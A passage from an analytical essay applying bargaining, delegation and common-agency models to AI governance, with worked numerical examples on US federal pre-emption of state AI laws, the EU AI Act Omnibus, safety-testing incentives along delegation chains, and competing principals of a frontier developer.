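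None of the models explains why 99 senators voted to remove the moratorium. Most likely, its supporters knew they would lose and saw nothing to gain from going on record. Even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it. The vote therefore overstates the opposition. The models also assume that proposers know what will pass, so they cannot explain why Republican leaders spent weeks on a provision that failed.

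### Later attempts at federal pre-emption

Supporters of pre-emption (overriding state laws with federal ones) kept looking for something to offer in exchange. After two failed attempts to attach it to unrelated bills, the White House and House Republicans planned to add it to a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. In December 2025, President Trump also tried to change the default without Congress by ordering federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order drew objections from both parties.

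In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that appears to offer concessions in exchange for votes. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, the largest developers would face independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In July the pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

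The elections of November 2026 then changed who would control the agenda. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the next House and 56 to 44 in the next Senate. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would preempt weaker state laws but keep stricter ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was reportedly considering going ahead without him.

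Krehbiel's model suggests that Trahan's version will struggle. Even if every Democrat supports it, it needs four Republican senators to end debate. To override a Trump veto, it needs 11 Republican senators and, with every House seat filled and voting, 31 more votes in the House. The White House wants a single national standard, but this version would add federal duties and leave the stricter state laws in force, so anyone who mainly wants uniform rules may prefer no law. Congress had passed nothing as of early December 2026, but this hardly counts as a successful prediction because the new members had not yet taken their seats.

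The model also doesn't explain why Trahan would make a bill harder to pass. She may want to set the terms for later bargaining, or to show voters where her party stands. A model with one bill and one vote leaves out both motives.

State legislatures are meanwhile changing the default. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argued at a panel in May that pre-emption gets harder the longer Congress waits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). Romer and Rosenthal's model suggests that as state rules multiply, companies should also be willing to accept heavier federal duties in exchange for uniform ones, which would make pre-emption easier. Both effects could occur at once, with the industry offering more while more senators have a state law to protect.

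Legislators also compete for the right to write the bill. Lau and colleagues mention a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. One would expect this from the Baron-Ferejohn model, in which the proposer in a group of three gets 0.7 of the total and the other two average 0.15 each.

### The EU AI Act and the Omnibus

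In the European Union, only the Commission can formally propose most laws. The Parliament and the Council of member states must both agree, and both can amend the proposal. To approve a law, the Council needs the votes of 55% of member states with 65% of the population. Blocking a law takes at least four states with more than 35% of the population.

In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Together they had almost half of the EU's population, so they needed only one more state to block the law. Bargaining models predict that the others would weaken the text just enough to win over part of this group. The final Act does put light duties on most such models and heavier ones only on the most powerful.

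But the negotiators then gathered far more support than they needed to win. Ambassadors from all 27 states endorsed the text in February 2024, and the Parliament approved it in March by 523 votes to 46. The Council's habit of seeking consensus may explain the unanimity among states. The models also don't explain why three countries so close to a veto accepted any binding rules. One possible reason is impatience, since the Parliament faced elections in June 2024. In the models, impatience means a lower discount factor, which reduces what a proposer must offer each partner.

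The Omnibus of 2026 fits Romer and Rosenthal's model better. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to start in August 2026, before the technical standards for meeting them were ready. If the institutions agreed on nothing, the duties would start anyway. The Commission, as the setter, proposed a delay in November 2025, and this unattractive default helped it get a large change. The amended law took effect in July 2026, days before the deadline, and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month.

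The Commission proposed linking the starting date to the availability of standards, but the Parliament and Council chose fixed dates. They also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. A model that allows amendments would therefore suit the EU better than one with a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

### Buying a coalition inside a developer or cabinet

Inside an organisation, the proposer can offer computing power, budgets or posts in exchange for votes. Suppose a developer's board contains the three baseline factions and decides by majority. The company is currently racing, and the factions value racing over pausing at +3, +1 and −5. Without such trades, the board votes two to one to keep racing.

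The example can be extended with a reserve of computing power worth 4 on the same invented scale. The reserve stays idle unless a majority agrees on how to use it. One faction makes a single offer covering both the policy and the reserve, and the others accept any offer that leaves them no worse off.

| Proposer | Best offer | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| C = 10 | Keep racing and take the whole reserve | Race |
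| C = 30 | Keep racing and take the whole reserve | Race |
| C = 90 | Pause, give 1 to the C = 30 faction and take 3 | Pause |

The doves can stop the race despite being outnumbered, because the C = 30 faction barely cares about the decision. If the board required unanimity, the doves would have to pay the other two factions 3 and 1, which would use up the reserve. They would still do it, since the pause is worth 5 to them. A rival company that knew all three values of C but not who controlled the reserve could not predict the decision.

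Side payments can also help the members at the two extremes form a coalition against the one in the middle. Agranov describes an experiment in which three members with different ideal policies bargained with or without money to divide as well. With money available, first proposals passed more often and the average policy moved away from the median member's ideal, as the theory predicted. At an AI developer, the head of products and the head of safety might strike a deal over the objections of a moderate research director.

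A faction that cares strongly about safety may get less of it as a result. *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods* (Volden and Wiseman, 2007) models a budget that can pay for private benefits and a shared good. In a developer, the shared good might be safety testing. A proposer can win the support of members who value the shared good highly by offering a small amount of it, and keep more of the budget for private purposes. In experiments, however, Agranov reports that groups provided substantially more of the shared good than predicted, and that stronger preferences for it did not reduce the amount provided.

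Members may also compete for the right to propose. *Orchestrating Organizational Politics* (2024) adds this contest to the Baron-Ferejohn model. Members exert effort to improve their chances of proposing, under rules that a designer sets beforehand. A chief executive could use such rules to favour the safety team, for instance by letting it draft the first version of each compute budget.

Evidence conflicts on how coalition parties divide cabinet posts. Suppose three parties have 45, 35 and 20 seats, so any two form a majority. If the largest party invites the second into government, the Baron-Ferejohn model with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 gives the partner 30% of the posts. Gamson's law, which says that parties share posts in proportion to the seats they bring, gives it 35/80, or 44%. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol, and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (Fréchette,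 Kagel and Morelli, 2005) notes that data from real coalition governments are closer to Gamson's law. The Baron-Ferejohn model did better in laboratory experiments. For a cabinet dividing ministries that oversee AI, the data from real governments seem the safer guide.

All these models assume that the proposer delivers what it promised. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. By then the team's two leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. A faction that expects a promise to be broken should demand what it was promised before it votes.

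## Modelling chains of delegation

A legislature that passes an AI law depends on others to carry it out, and they may fail to do so. Similarly, OpenAI's managers reportedly failed to provide the computing power promised to the safety team. Principal-agent theory models this problem as a principal delegating a task to an agent that has its own interests or information.

*The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (2021) describes a trade-off that states face when they back foreign rebel groups. The state avoids the burden of confronting its enemy directly but gives up some control over its foreign policy. Similarly, a government that relies on private AI developers gains expertise it lacks but gives up some control.

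### Hidden information and hidden action

Hidden information is something the agent knows and the principal does not when they agree on terms. Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection, because the terms on offer may attract the wrong agents. Suppose a government wants to fund careful developers, who each spend 2 on safety, but cannot tell them from careless ones, who spend nothing. A grant of 1 attracts only careless developers, and a grant of 3 attracts both kinds.

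An audit can separate careful developers from careless ones. Suppose careful developers pass 90% of the time and careless ones 30%. If passing earns a grant of 4 and applying costs 1.5, a careful developer expects to gain 2.1 and a careless one to lose 0.3, so only careful developers apply.

Hidden action, which economists call moral hazard, is something the agent does, or fails to do, after the arrangement begins. If a thorough safety test and a hasty one both find nothing, a manager reading the reports cannot tell which one the team ran.

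Both problems recur along a chain of delegation. *War is Governance* traces one such chain from civil society to elected officials, from officials to military commanders, and on down the ranks. In AI, a legislature passes a safety law, an agency turns it into rules, a developer applies the rules, and a research team runs the tests. The agency and the developer each act as an agent of the link above and a principal to the link below.

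### What each layer costs

Suppose an AI model has a dangerous flaw. A safety team catches it 50% of the time without effort and 90% of the time with effort, which costs the team 1. The developer cannot see the effort, so it pays a bonus b only if the team catches the flaw. The team makes the effort if 0.9b − 1 is at least 0.5b, so b must be at least 2.5. With b = 2.5, the developer expects to pay 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25. This is more than the effort costs, because a team that makes no effort still has a 50% chance of the bonus.

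Now suppose a government wants the developer to offer that bonus. It pays the developer G if the flaw becomes known. Offering the team's bonus raises the chance of receiving G by 40 percentage points and costs the developer 2.25, so G must be at least 2.25/0.4 = 5.625. The government expects to pay 0.9 × 5.625, or about 5.06.

| Who receives the bonus | Smallest bonus that works | Expected cost to the payer | What the recipient keeps after its own costs |
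|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Developer | 5.625 | 5.06 | 2.81 |
| Agency | 12.66 | 11.39 | 6.33 |

Each layer multiplies the cost by 0.9/(0.9 − 0.5) = 2.25. The multiplier is larger when effort makes less difference. If a team that made no effort caught the flaw 80% of the time rather than 50%, each layer would multiply the cost by 9, and two layers would multiply it by 81.

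The extra cost can stop a government from paying for tests it wants. Suppose an uncaught flaw has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which brings a loss of C and destroys a prize worth 10. Catching the flaw is then worth 2, 4 and 10 to factions with C = 10, 30 and 90, respectively.

| Arrangement | Expected cost | What catching the flaw must be worth | Factions willing to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
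| The government runs the tests itself | 1 | 2.5 | C = 30 and C = 90 |
| The government pays the team | 2.25 | 5.63 | C = 90 |
| The government pays the developer, which pays the team | 5.06 | 12.66 | None |

Even a government made up entirely of doves would settle for the 50% test if it had to act through the developer. A rival that knew only the government's C would expect more careful testing than this.

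### Penalties, monitoring and motivation

These costs depend on several assumptions. Pay can never be negative, and principals observe only whether someone catches the flaw. Neither the team nor the developer cares about catching it for its own sake, and the developer answers to one government, with no investors or customers pressing it to pursue other goals.

If pay could be negative, the developer could require the team to pay a deposit of 1.25 and still pay it 2.5 for a catch. The team would make the effort for an expected net payment of 1, which is what the effort costs. The government could make the same arrangement with the developer, and the total would stay at 1 however many layers there were. But a research team has little money to forfeit, and even a large developer could not cover the damage from a catastrophe.

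Monitoring the team directly also reduces the government's expected cost. If the developer could see the team's effort, it could pay 1 for the effort itself, and the government's cost would fall from 5.06 to 2.25. If government inspectors could see the effort and pay the team for it, the cost would fall to 1. The government would therefore gain from such inspectors as long as they cost less than 4.06.

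The inspectors could be foreign. *War is Governance* argues that a state can best control its forces in wartime by relying on outsiders to monitor and discipline them, and a treaty could do something similar for AI. In the baseline game, a developer with C = 10 keeps racing in secret unless the expected penalty exceeds 3. If domestic inspectors have a 20% chance of catching it, the fine must exceed 15. If foreign inspectors raise the chance to 60%, a fine just above 5 is enough. Giving a rival access may therefore increase a government's control over its own laboratories.

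Some agents need less inducement because they care about the work or the organisation. The American Interest's *principled agents* (2013) recalls a 1994 article in which the political scientist John DiIulio criticised the economists' framework. At the US Federal Bureau of Prisons, DiIulio had found people who worked hard out of commitment to the organisation. If the safety team values catching the flaw at 1 for its own sake, the bonus it needs falls to 1.5 and the government's expected cost falls from 5.06 to 3.04. If the team values catching it at 2.5, it needs no bonus.

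### When an ally is the wrong choice

If motivated agents are cheaper, a principal should presumably choose agents who share its views. Political scientists call this the ally principle. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, notes that standard models support it when the candidates are fully informed and differ only in their preferences. Those models treat each agency as one player.

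Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, prefer to model individuals because a researcher can check the mechanisms. They acknowledge that it is hard to combine many pairs of individuals into an account of a whole agency. Jo takes a small step in that direction by dividing the agency into a boss and a subordinate. The subordinate sets a policy, and the boss can accept it or change it at a fixed cost.

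Suppose a legislature wants AI development to proceed at a pace of 5, while an agency's permanent staff want a pace of 9. The head of the agency finds it worth overruling the staff only if they set a pace more than 3 points from the head's own ideal. The staff therefore set the fastest pace the head will tolerate, up to 9.

| Pace the head wants | Pace the staff set |
|---|---|
| 6 to 12 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 |
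| 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 3 |

A head who agrees with the legislature delivers 8. To get 5, the legislature has to appoint someone who wants 2, which Jo calls the overshooting effect. The principle can also fail when the legislature chooses between whole agencies. An agency with a head at 4 and staff at 7 produces a pace of 7. An agency with a head at 2 and staff at 9 produces the 5 that the legislature wants, although both its head and its staff are further from the legislature's view.

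An outsider could easily misread such an appointment. A rival that sees a committed dove take over the agency may expect a pace of 2 and get 5. Replacing a head who wants 11 with one who wants 7 does not change the pace, because the staff get 9 under both.

The divided agency also fails the single-player test. Suppose the head wants 5 and the agency chooses between two options at a time. It chooses 9 over 7 and 7 over 5, because overruling the staff would gain the head only 2 points. But it chooses 5 over 9, because overruling the staff then gains the head 4 points.

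Jo's extensions show how much depends on the head's powers:

- If the head notices the staff's choice only half the time, a gap of more than 6 points leads the staff to set their own ideal and hope. A head at 2 would then produce 2 or 9 with equal probability. The legislature does best with a head at 3, who produces 6. The ally principle returns if the gap is this large in every available agency.
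- If larger changes cost the head more, the staff always get their way. For example, if the head moves any proposal halfway towards 5, the staff propose 13 and end up with 9. The legislature should then look for allied staff and ignore the head's views.

The evidence on the ally principle is mixed and mostly indirect. Researchers usually compare periods when one party controls the government with periods of divided control, assuming that a united government can appoint closer allies. Jo cites a study of major American laws after the Second World War that found less delegation under divided government, and a study of state welfare policy from 1935 to 1996 that found no link. Jo's model suggests that results will vary in this way, but it doesn't predict where each result will occur. It also assumes the legislature knows how much the head will tolerate. If the head who wants 2 turned out to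 overrule any pace more than half a point away, the result would be 2.5.

### Gambling to stay in office

The public is a principal too, and it usually knows less than the leader it elects. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) modelled how the public can deter leaders from fighting too readily or too reluctantly. The public cannot tell whether a war was a good decision at the time, so it has to judge the leader by the result, and it sometimes dismisses a leader who made the best possible choice but was unlucky.

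The threat of dismissal deters leaders from starting reckless wars, but it can also lead them to continue a war that is going badly and that a well-informed public would end. They will lose office if they stop, but might still win if they continue. Downs and Rocke call this "gambling for resurrection".

The same reasoning applies to a leader who is losing an AI race. Suppose the leader can concede, which is worth 0 to the public, or try to catch up by skipping safety tests. Skipping them gives a 30% chance of a win worth 10, a 55% chance of a safe loss worth 0 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe worth −30. The gamble is worth 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 to the public, so the public would rather concede. The leader shares the public's payoffs but also values office at 10 and will keep it only by winning. The leader therefore values the gamble at −1.5 + 3 = 1.5 and takes it.

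A state's C does not predict its behaviour well in this situation, since neither the public nor the leader has changed their view of catastrophe. Their interests diverge because of the rule for dismissing leaders. A leader would do better to concede if doing so left more than a 15% chance of staying in office. But a public that forgave every failed race would encourage leaders to start hopeless ones.

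Goemans and Fey (2008) show in *Risky but Rational* that leaders may gamble merely because their supporters cannot commit to overlooking a bad result, even when nobody hides anything. Suppose a leader needs a majority of 100 supporters, each of whom backs the leader with a probability equal to the outcome, scored from 0 to 1.

| Expected outcome | Chance of survival if it is certain | Gamble with the same average | Chance of survival with the gamble |
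|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2% | 0.2 or 0.6, equally likely | 49% |
| 0.6 | 97% | 0.4 or 0.8, equally likely | 51% |

A leader should gamble when behind and avoid risk when ahead. A government might therefore become reckless soon after losing a narrow lead, even though its members have not changed.

Their case study is Germany's decision in the winter of 1916–17 to let submarines attack merchant ships without restriction. German leaders knew that this would probably bring the United States into the war, as it did. Britain knew how dangerous the submarines were but would not offer terms that might have made the gamble unnecessary. Goemans and Fey argue that hidden information does not explain this well, since both sides understood the risk. One case cannot show how common the pattern is, but it suggests that the frontrunner in an AI race could offer the laggard's leader a settlement good enough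 for that leader to survive at home. This makes sense only if the settlement is less bad for the frontrunner than the danger of the gamble.

### Safety rules for one link of the supply chain

Work also passes between companies when a generalist builds a general-purpose model and a specialist, such as a medical software company, adapts it for a particular use. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show that a minimum safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

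In the simplest version of the model, the generalist raises safety from zero to some level, and the specialist can then raise it further. Each pays the square of the amount it adds. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals the final safety level, and here the companies split it evenly. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to safety.

| Legal minimum | Generalist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
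|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.35 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the generalist, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With a minimum of 0.40, the generalist can skip its own safety work and rely on the specialist to do everything the law requires. The generalist loses a little revenue but saves the whole cost of that work. The specialist complies because a small profit is better than none. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one improves safety at the specialist's expense.

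Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum just below the unregulated safety level will backfire whenever the companies share revenue and costs rise with the square of the work. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the generalist takes more of the revenue. In their model of products that differ in performance as well as safety, backfiring remains possible as long as the market rewards some investment in both and work on one doesn't make the other too expensive. It can occur when the law covers both companies, but not when it covers only the generalist.

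The last row of the table shows that stricter rules for both companies can double safety and raise both profits. The companies could not reach this result with a promise alone, because once the generalist had added 0.50, the specialist would add only 0.25, leaving the generalist with a profit of 0.125. A law that binds both removes that risk, which may be one reason some developers ask for regulation.

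The model fits some dangers better than others. If customers do not pay for safety at all, safety without regulation is already zero, so a minimum cannot lower it. If a specialist cannot remove a dangerous capability from the AI model it buys, the generalist cannot leave the removal to it. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum. If the generalist added nothing because it expected the specialist to meet a minimum of 0.49, and the specialist secretly added only its usual 0.25, final safety would be half its level without the law.

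## Modelling several principals competing to influence one developer

Models of delegation usually give each agent one principal. A frontier AI developer has several, such as investors who want revenue, a defence ministry that wants military tools and a regulator that wants safety tests. This is common agency, which *Common Agency and Coordination* (Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, 1997) defines as a relationship in which several principals simultaneously try to influence one agent.

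A developer chooses some of its principals, for example by selling shares or signing a cloud contract. Others have authority over it whether it wants them or not. It can escape a regulator, for example, only by leaving the regulator's market. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) call such cases intrinsic, and one of their examples is a brand manager who reports to both the marketing and the financial vice-president.

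### The menu auction

Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, set out the standard model:

1. Each principal offers a menu of payments, one for each action the agent might take. All the principals make their offers at the same time, and an offer can be zero.
2. The agent adds up the offers for each action, subtracts anything the action costs it, and takes the action with the highest total.
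3. Each principal pays what it offered for that action and nothing else.

The principals know how much each of them values every action, and they always pay what they promised.

Suppose three principals have the same catastrophe costs as the baseline factions, so their race gains are +3, +1 and −5. The developer cares only about the payments.

| Principal | Offer for racing | Offer for pausing | Net gain if the developer pauses |
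|---|---|---|---|
| C = 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C = 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C = 90 | 0 | 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The totals are equal and the developer pauses. The C = 90 principal could break the tie by adding a tiny amount, while the other two have already offered everything racing is worth to them. If the C = 90 principal offered less than 4, the developer would race.

These offers are truthful in the model's technical sense. A principal's offers are truthful if each action the agent doesn't take would either give the principal the same net payoff as the chosen action, or leave it worse off even though it offers nothing for that action. The difference between its offers for two actions then equals the difference in how much it values them, unless that would require a negative offer. When all principals make truthful offers, the agent picks the action with the largest joint gain for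 itself and the principals. Here that is pausing, which is worth 5 in total, compared with 4 for racing.

A single player with C = 43.3 could represent this developer, but only while the same principals can bid on the same terms.

| Situation | Choice | Total paid to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| All three can bid freely | Pause | 4 |
| The C = 90 principal can pay at most 3 | Race | 3 |
| The C = 90 principal is unorganised and cannot bid | Race | 0 |
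| The C = 10 principal pays in chips that are worth 1.5 times their cost to the developer | Race | 5 |
| The developer has a race gain of its own of +3 | Race | 2 |

The developer earns most when its principals disagree strongly and can all pay. When the C = 90 principal drops out, the other two get the race they want without having to pay the developer. In the fourth case, the C = 10 principal has more influence because rewarding the developer costs it little, as it might for a cloud company with idle chips.

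Caring more does not necessarily help a principal. If racing were worth 3.5 instead of 3 to the C = 10 principal, the developer would still pause and that principal would still gain nothing. The C = 90 principal would have to pay 4.5, and the developer would keep the difference.

### When principals settle on a bad outcome

A menu auction usually has other equilibria, and some of them forgo joint gains. The developer in the first example always pauses when its only options are racing and pausing, but a third option can change this. Suppose an investor and a regulator bid over three programmes, where the regulator's payments might be grants or government contracts.

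| | Race | Race with safety tests | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the investor | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Worth to the regulator | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Investor's offers in a bad equilibrium | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator's offers in a bad equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Investor's truthful offers | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Regulator's truthful offers | 0 | 1 | 3 |

In the bad equilibrium, the developer pauses, the investor gets nothing and the regulator keeps 1. Both principals would prefer to share the cost of a tested race, but neither will bid for it alone, because matching the other offers would cost 4 and the tests are worth only 3 to each. With truthful offers, the developer runs the tested race, the investor keeps 1 and the regulator keeps 2. The developer then receives 3, compared with 4 in the bad equilibrium, so it has a reason to keep its principals from coordinating.

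Bernheim and Whinston give two arguments for expecting truthful offers. First, a principal always has a truthful best reply, whatever the others bid, so it loses nothing by bidding truthfully. Second, truthful equilibria hold even when the principals can talk to each other, because no group of them can agree on a change that benefits them all and that none of them would then want to undermine. In their example, two bidders compete for an object that the seller can split in two. Four of the six equilibria they list allocate it inefficiently. The seller receives 3 in the truthful equilibrium and between 5 and 7 in the others.

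The second argument is weaker for AI because a defence ministry and a foreign regulator may never discuss their offers to a developer, and secrecy rules may forbid them to. A modeller who assumes truthful offers in such a case may predict a compromise that neither of them bids for.

### Limited budgets and people who cannot bid

The original model assumes that each extra unit of money a principal pays hurts it equally, however much it has already paid. Dixit and colleagues drop this assumption and allow limits on what each principal can pay. Suppose paying an amount c lowers the C = 90 principal's payoff by c²/3, because it has to cut more important spending as the payment grows. The principal will then pay at most about 3.9 for a pause worth 5, and the developer races. A richer principal with the same fear of catastrophe would have paid enough to stop the developer from racing.

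They prove that truthful equilibria are still efficient, meaning that no other feasible action and payments could make one participant better off without hurting another. But the participants are only the agent and the principals who bid. If the C = 90 principal represents an unorganised public that does not bid, racing is efficient for the participants, even though the public loses 5 and the two bidders together gain only 4.

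The result changes if the developer cares about people who do not bid. A developer that counted the public's loss at more than 80% of its full value, and otherwise cared only about payments, would pause. Dixit and colleagues show that a government which gives some weight to everyone makes choices that are Pareto efficient for the whole population. Pareto efficiency is a low standard, because racing meets it as long as one person would be worse off under a pause.

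Competition can also leave the principals with nothing. Suppose a developer has ten units of early access to a new model, and two cloud partners each value a unit at 1. If neither bids, the developer gives them five units each. Either could then get all ten for a small payment, so they face a prisoner's dilemma and bid against each other until the developer collects the full value of 10. In Dixit and colleagues' version, a government with two or more lobbies captures the entire gain in the same way, while a single lobby would keep it all.

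Lobbies might therefore prefer a government that can use only inefficient tools, such as production subsidies. Moving these subsidies from one industry to another is costly for the government, so each lobby keeps some bargaining power. Dixit and colleagues suggest this as one reason inefficient policies persist.

### Tests on trade policy

The best-known application is Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's *Protection for Sale* (1994), in which industries offer campaign contributions to a government that sets tariffs. The government cares about both contributions and voters' welfare. The model predicts a tariff t for each industry:

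t/(1 + t) = (I − α)/(a + α) × z/e

I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 otherwise. α is the share of the population that lobbies represent, and a is the weight on a dollar of welfare relative to a dollar of contributions. z is the industry's output divided by imports, and e measures how strongly imports respond to prices. Industries with lobbies get tariffs, while imports in industries without lobbies are subsidised because I − α is negative.

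Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi tested this in 1999 on American trade barriers from 1983 and found that the pattern across industries fitted the predictions. They estimated that welfare had about 98% of the weight in the government's objective, which puts *a* at about 49. In 2000, Kishore Gawande and Usree Bandyopadhyay also found the predicted pattern, but they estimated *a* to be in the thousands.

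Such high values are hard to reconcile with the idea of a government selling protection. For an industry that has a lobby and whose output is five times imports, with e = 1 and α = 0.85, the formula gives a tariff of 68% if a is 1, but only 1.5% if a is 49.

The tests also depend on which industries count as organised. Nearly all industries made some political contributions, so researchers had to choose a cutoff. Susumu Imai, Hajime Katayama and Kala Krishna devised a test that avoids this choice. When they applied it in 2013 to Gawande and Bandyopadhyay's data, they found no evidence for the model. The evidence for the theory is therefore mixed even in trade, where tariffs and contributions are public. Most offers to AI developers are private, and nobody has comparable estimates of how developers weigh money against other goals.

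### When the principals cannot see effort

Menu auction models assume that everyone can see what the agent does. If effort is hidden, principals who act separately weaken the agent's incentives. Avinash Dixit developed this argument in the 1990s, and *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (Dixit, 1997) uses it to compare companies with public bodies.

The lecture notes *Incentives for Effort* (2009) derive the result. Suppose a developer works on capabilities and on safety. An investor values each unit of capability results at 10, and a regulator values each unit of safety results at 10. Both principals see only the results, which depend partly on luck, and the developer dislikes risk. If the principals act together, the best bonus per unit of either result is 10/(1 + r), where r is the developer's aversion to risk multiplied by the amount of luck and by how quickly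 effort becomes costly. With r = 1, the bonus is 5.

When the investor and the regulator act separately, the investor pays the developer 6.67 per unit of capability results but deducts 3.33 per unit of safety results. The regulator pays 6.67 for safety and deducts 3.33 for capability, so the developer receives a net bonus of only 3.33 per unit of either. The investor gains from its deduction because it discourages work that only the regulator wants. The developer then needs less compensation for its effort, so the investor can lower its fixed payment.

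With n principals, the net bonus falls to 10/(1 + nr), so five principals would leave a bonus of 1.67. Forbidding each principal to reward or punish the result that another principal cares about would restore it to 5. Such a ban is hard to enforce when the principals are political bodies. An investor, for instance, can complain about delays without mentioning safety. The problem disappears if r is zero, so it should matter less for a developer that can easily absorb bad luck.

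Principals with identical goals can also fail to control an agent. If an audit costs 2 and is worth 1.5 to each of two agencies, neither will pay for it alone, although together they would gain 1 by sharing the cost.

### The principals of a frontier developer

| Principal | Possible rewards | Possible threats | Problem for the modeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Funding in stages | Withholding the next stage | They may disagree among themselves |
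| Cloud partners | Computing power, access to customers | Slower supply | They may also build rival models |
| Military agencies | Contracts | Exclusion from defence work | Secrecy hides many offers |
| Civilian agencies | Permits, purchases, lighter rules | Fines, lawsuits | New officials may withdraw an offer |
| Foreign regulators | Access to their market | Fines, bans | They can rarely pay the developer |
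| Staff | Effort, staying at the company | Resignations, public protest | They may be too divided to bid |

OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 is a clear case of principals with conflicting aims. A nonprofit controlled the company, and in December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control and turn its commercial arm into a more conventional business. In spring 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, were examining the plan and could sue to stop it.

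In May 2025, after talks with the offices of both attorneys general, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring went ahead in October on that basis. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26%, and neither attorney general opposed the deal. SoftBank completed its investment in December.

SoftBank's payment is unusually easy to observe because $20 billion depended on a single decision by a set date. The attorneys general offered no money, and their threat was a lawsuit. The outcome resembles the tested race in the example above, since investors got a company in which they could hold ordinary shares and officials kept a charity in charge. But a veto model may explain this outcome better than bidding does. If OpenAI could not realistically proceed without the consent of the two attorneys general's offices, those offices were veto players, and the model explains the concession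 without assigning a monetary value to their preferences.

### Broken promises

Once a developer has paused, a principal that promised to pay 4 would save 4 by not paying. If the developer thinks the C = 90 principal is 70% likely to keep its word, even an offer of 5 is worth only 3.5, so the other two principals can win by handing over chips worth 4 immediately. The C = 90 principal can match them only if the developer thinks it is at least 80% likely to pay.

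Governments have particular trouble making credible promises to a developer because a new administration can cancel them. Paying in instalments as the developer meets its obligations reduces the problem, since neither side then has much to lose at any one time.

### Threats that are not payments

A fine fits easily into the menu auction, because the principal receives what the developer loses. Bernheim and Whinston show how to convert a game with such negative payments into one where every offer is zero or more. A threat to destroy the developer's business is different because it costs the principal nothing if the developer gives in, so a principal with little at stake can win. Suppose the C = 30 principal, which gains only 1 from racing, could inflict a loss of 6 on a developer that pauses. The C = 90 principal would pay at most 5 for a pause, so the developer would race even though pausing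 has the larger joint gain.

Such a threat has to be believable. If inflicting the loss would lower the C = 30 principal's own payoff by 2, that principal would have no reason to carry out the threat after the developer had paused, unless it wanted to deter other developers.

The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic involved a threat of this kind. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that Anthropic held one of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts of up to $200 million, and that the department wanted to use its Claude model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a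 supply chain risk, which required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports Anthropic's warning that this could cost it billions of dollars, so the punishment may have been at least ten times the contract's maximum value.

Because the two restrictions were Anthropic's own, a modeller should include them in the developer's preferences instead of inventing a second principal to explain them. Anthropic's refusal suggests that it valued the restrictions more than the contract plus avoiding the expected punishment, or that it underestimated the punishment.

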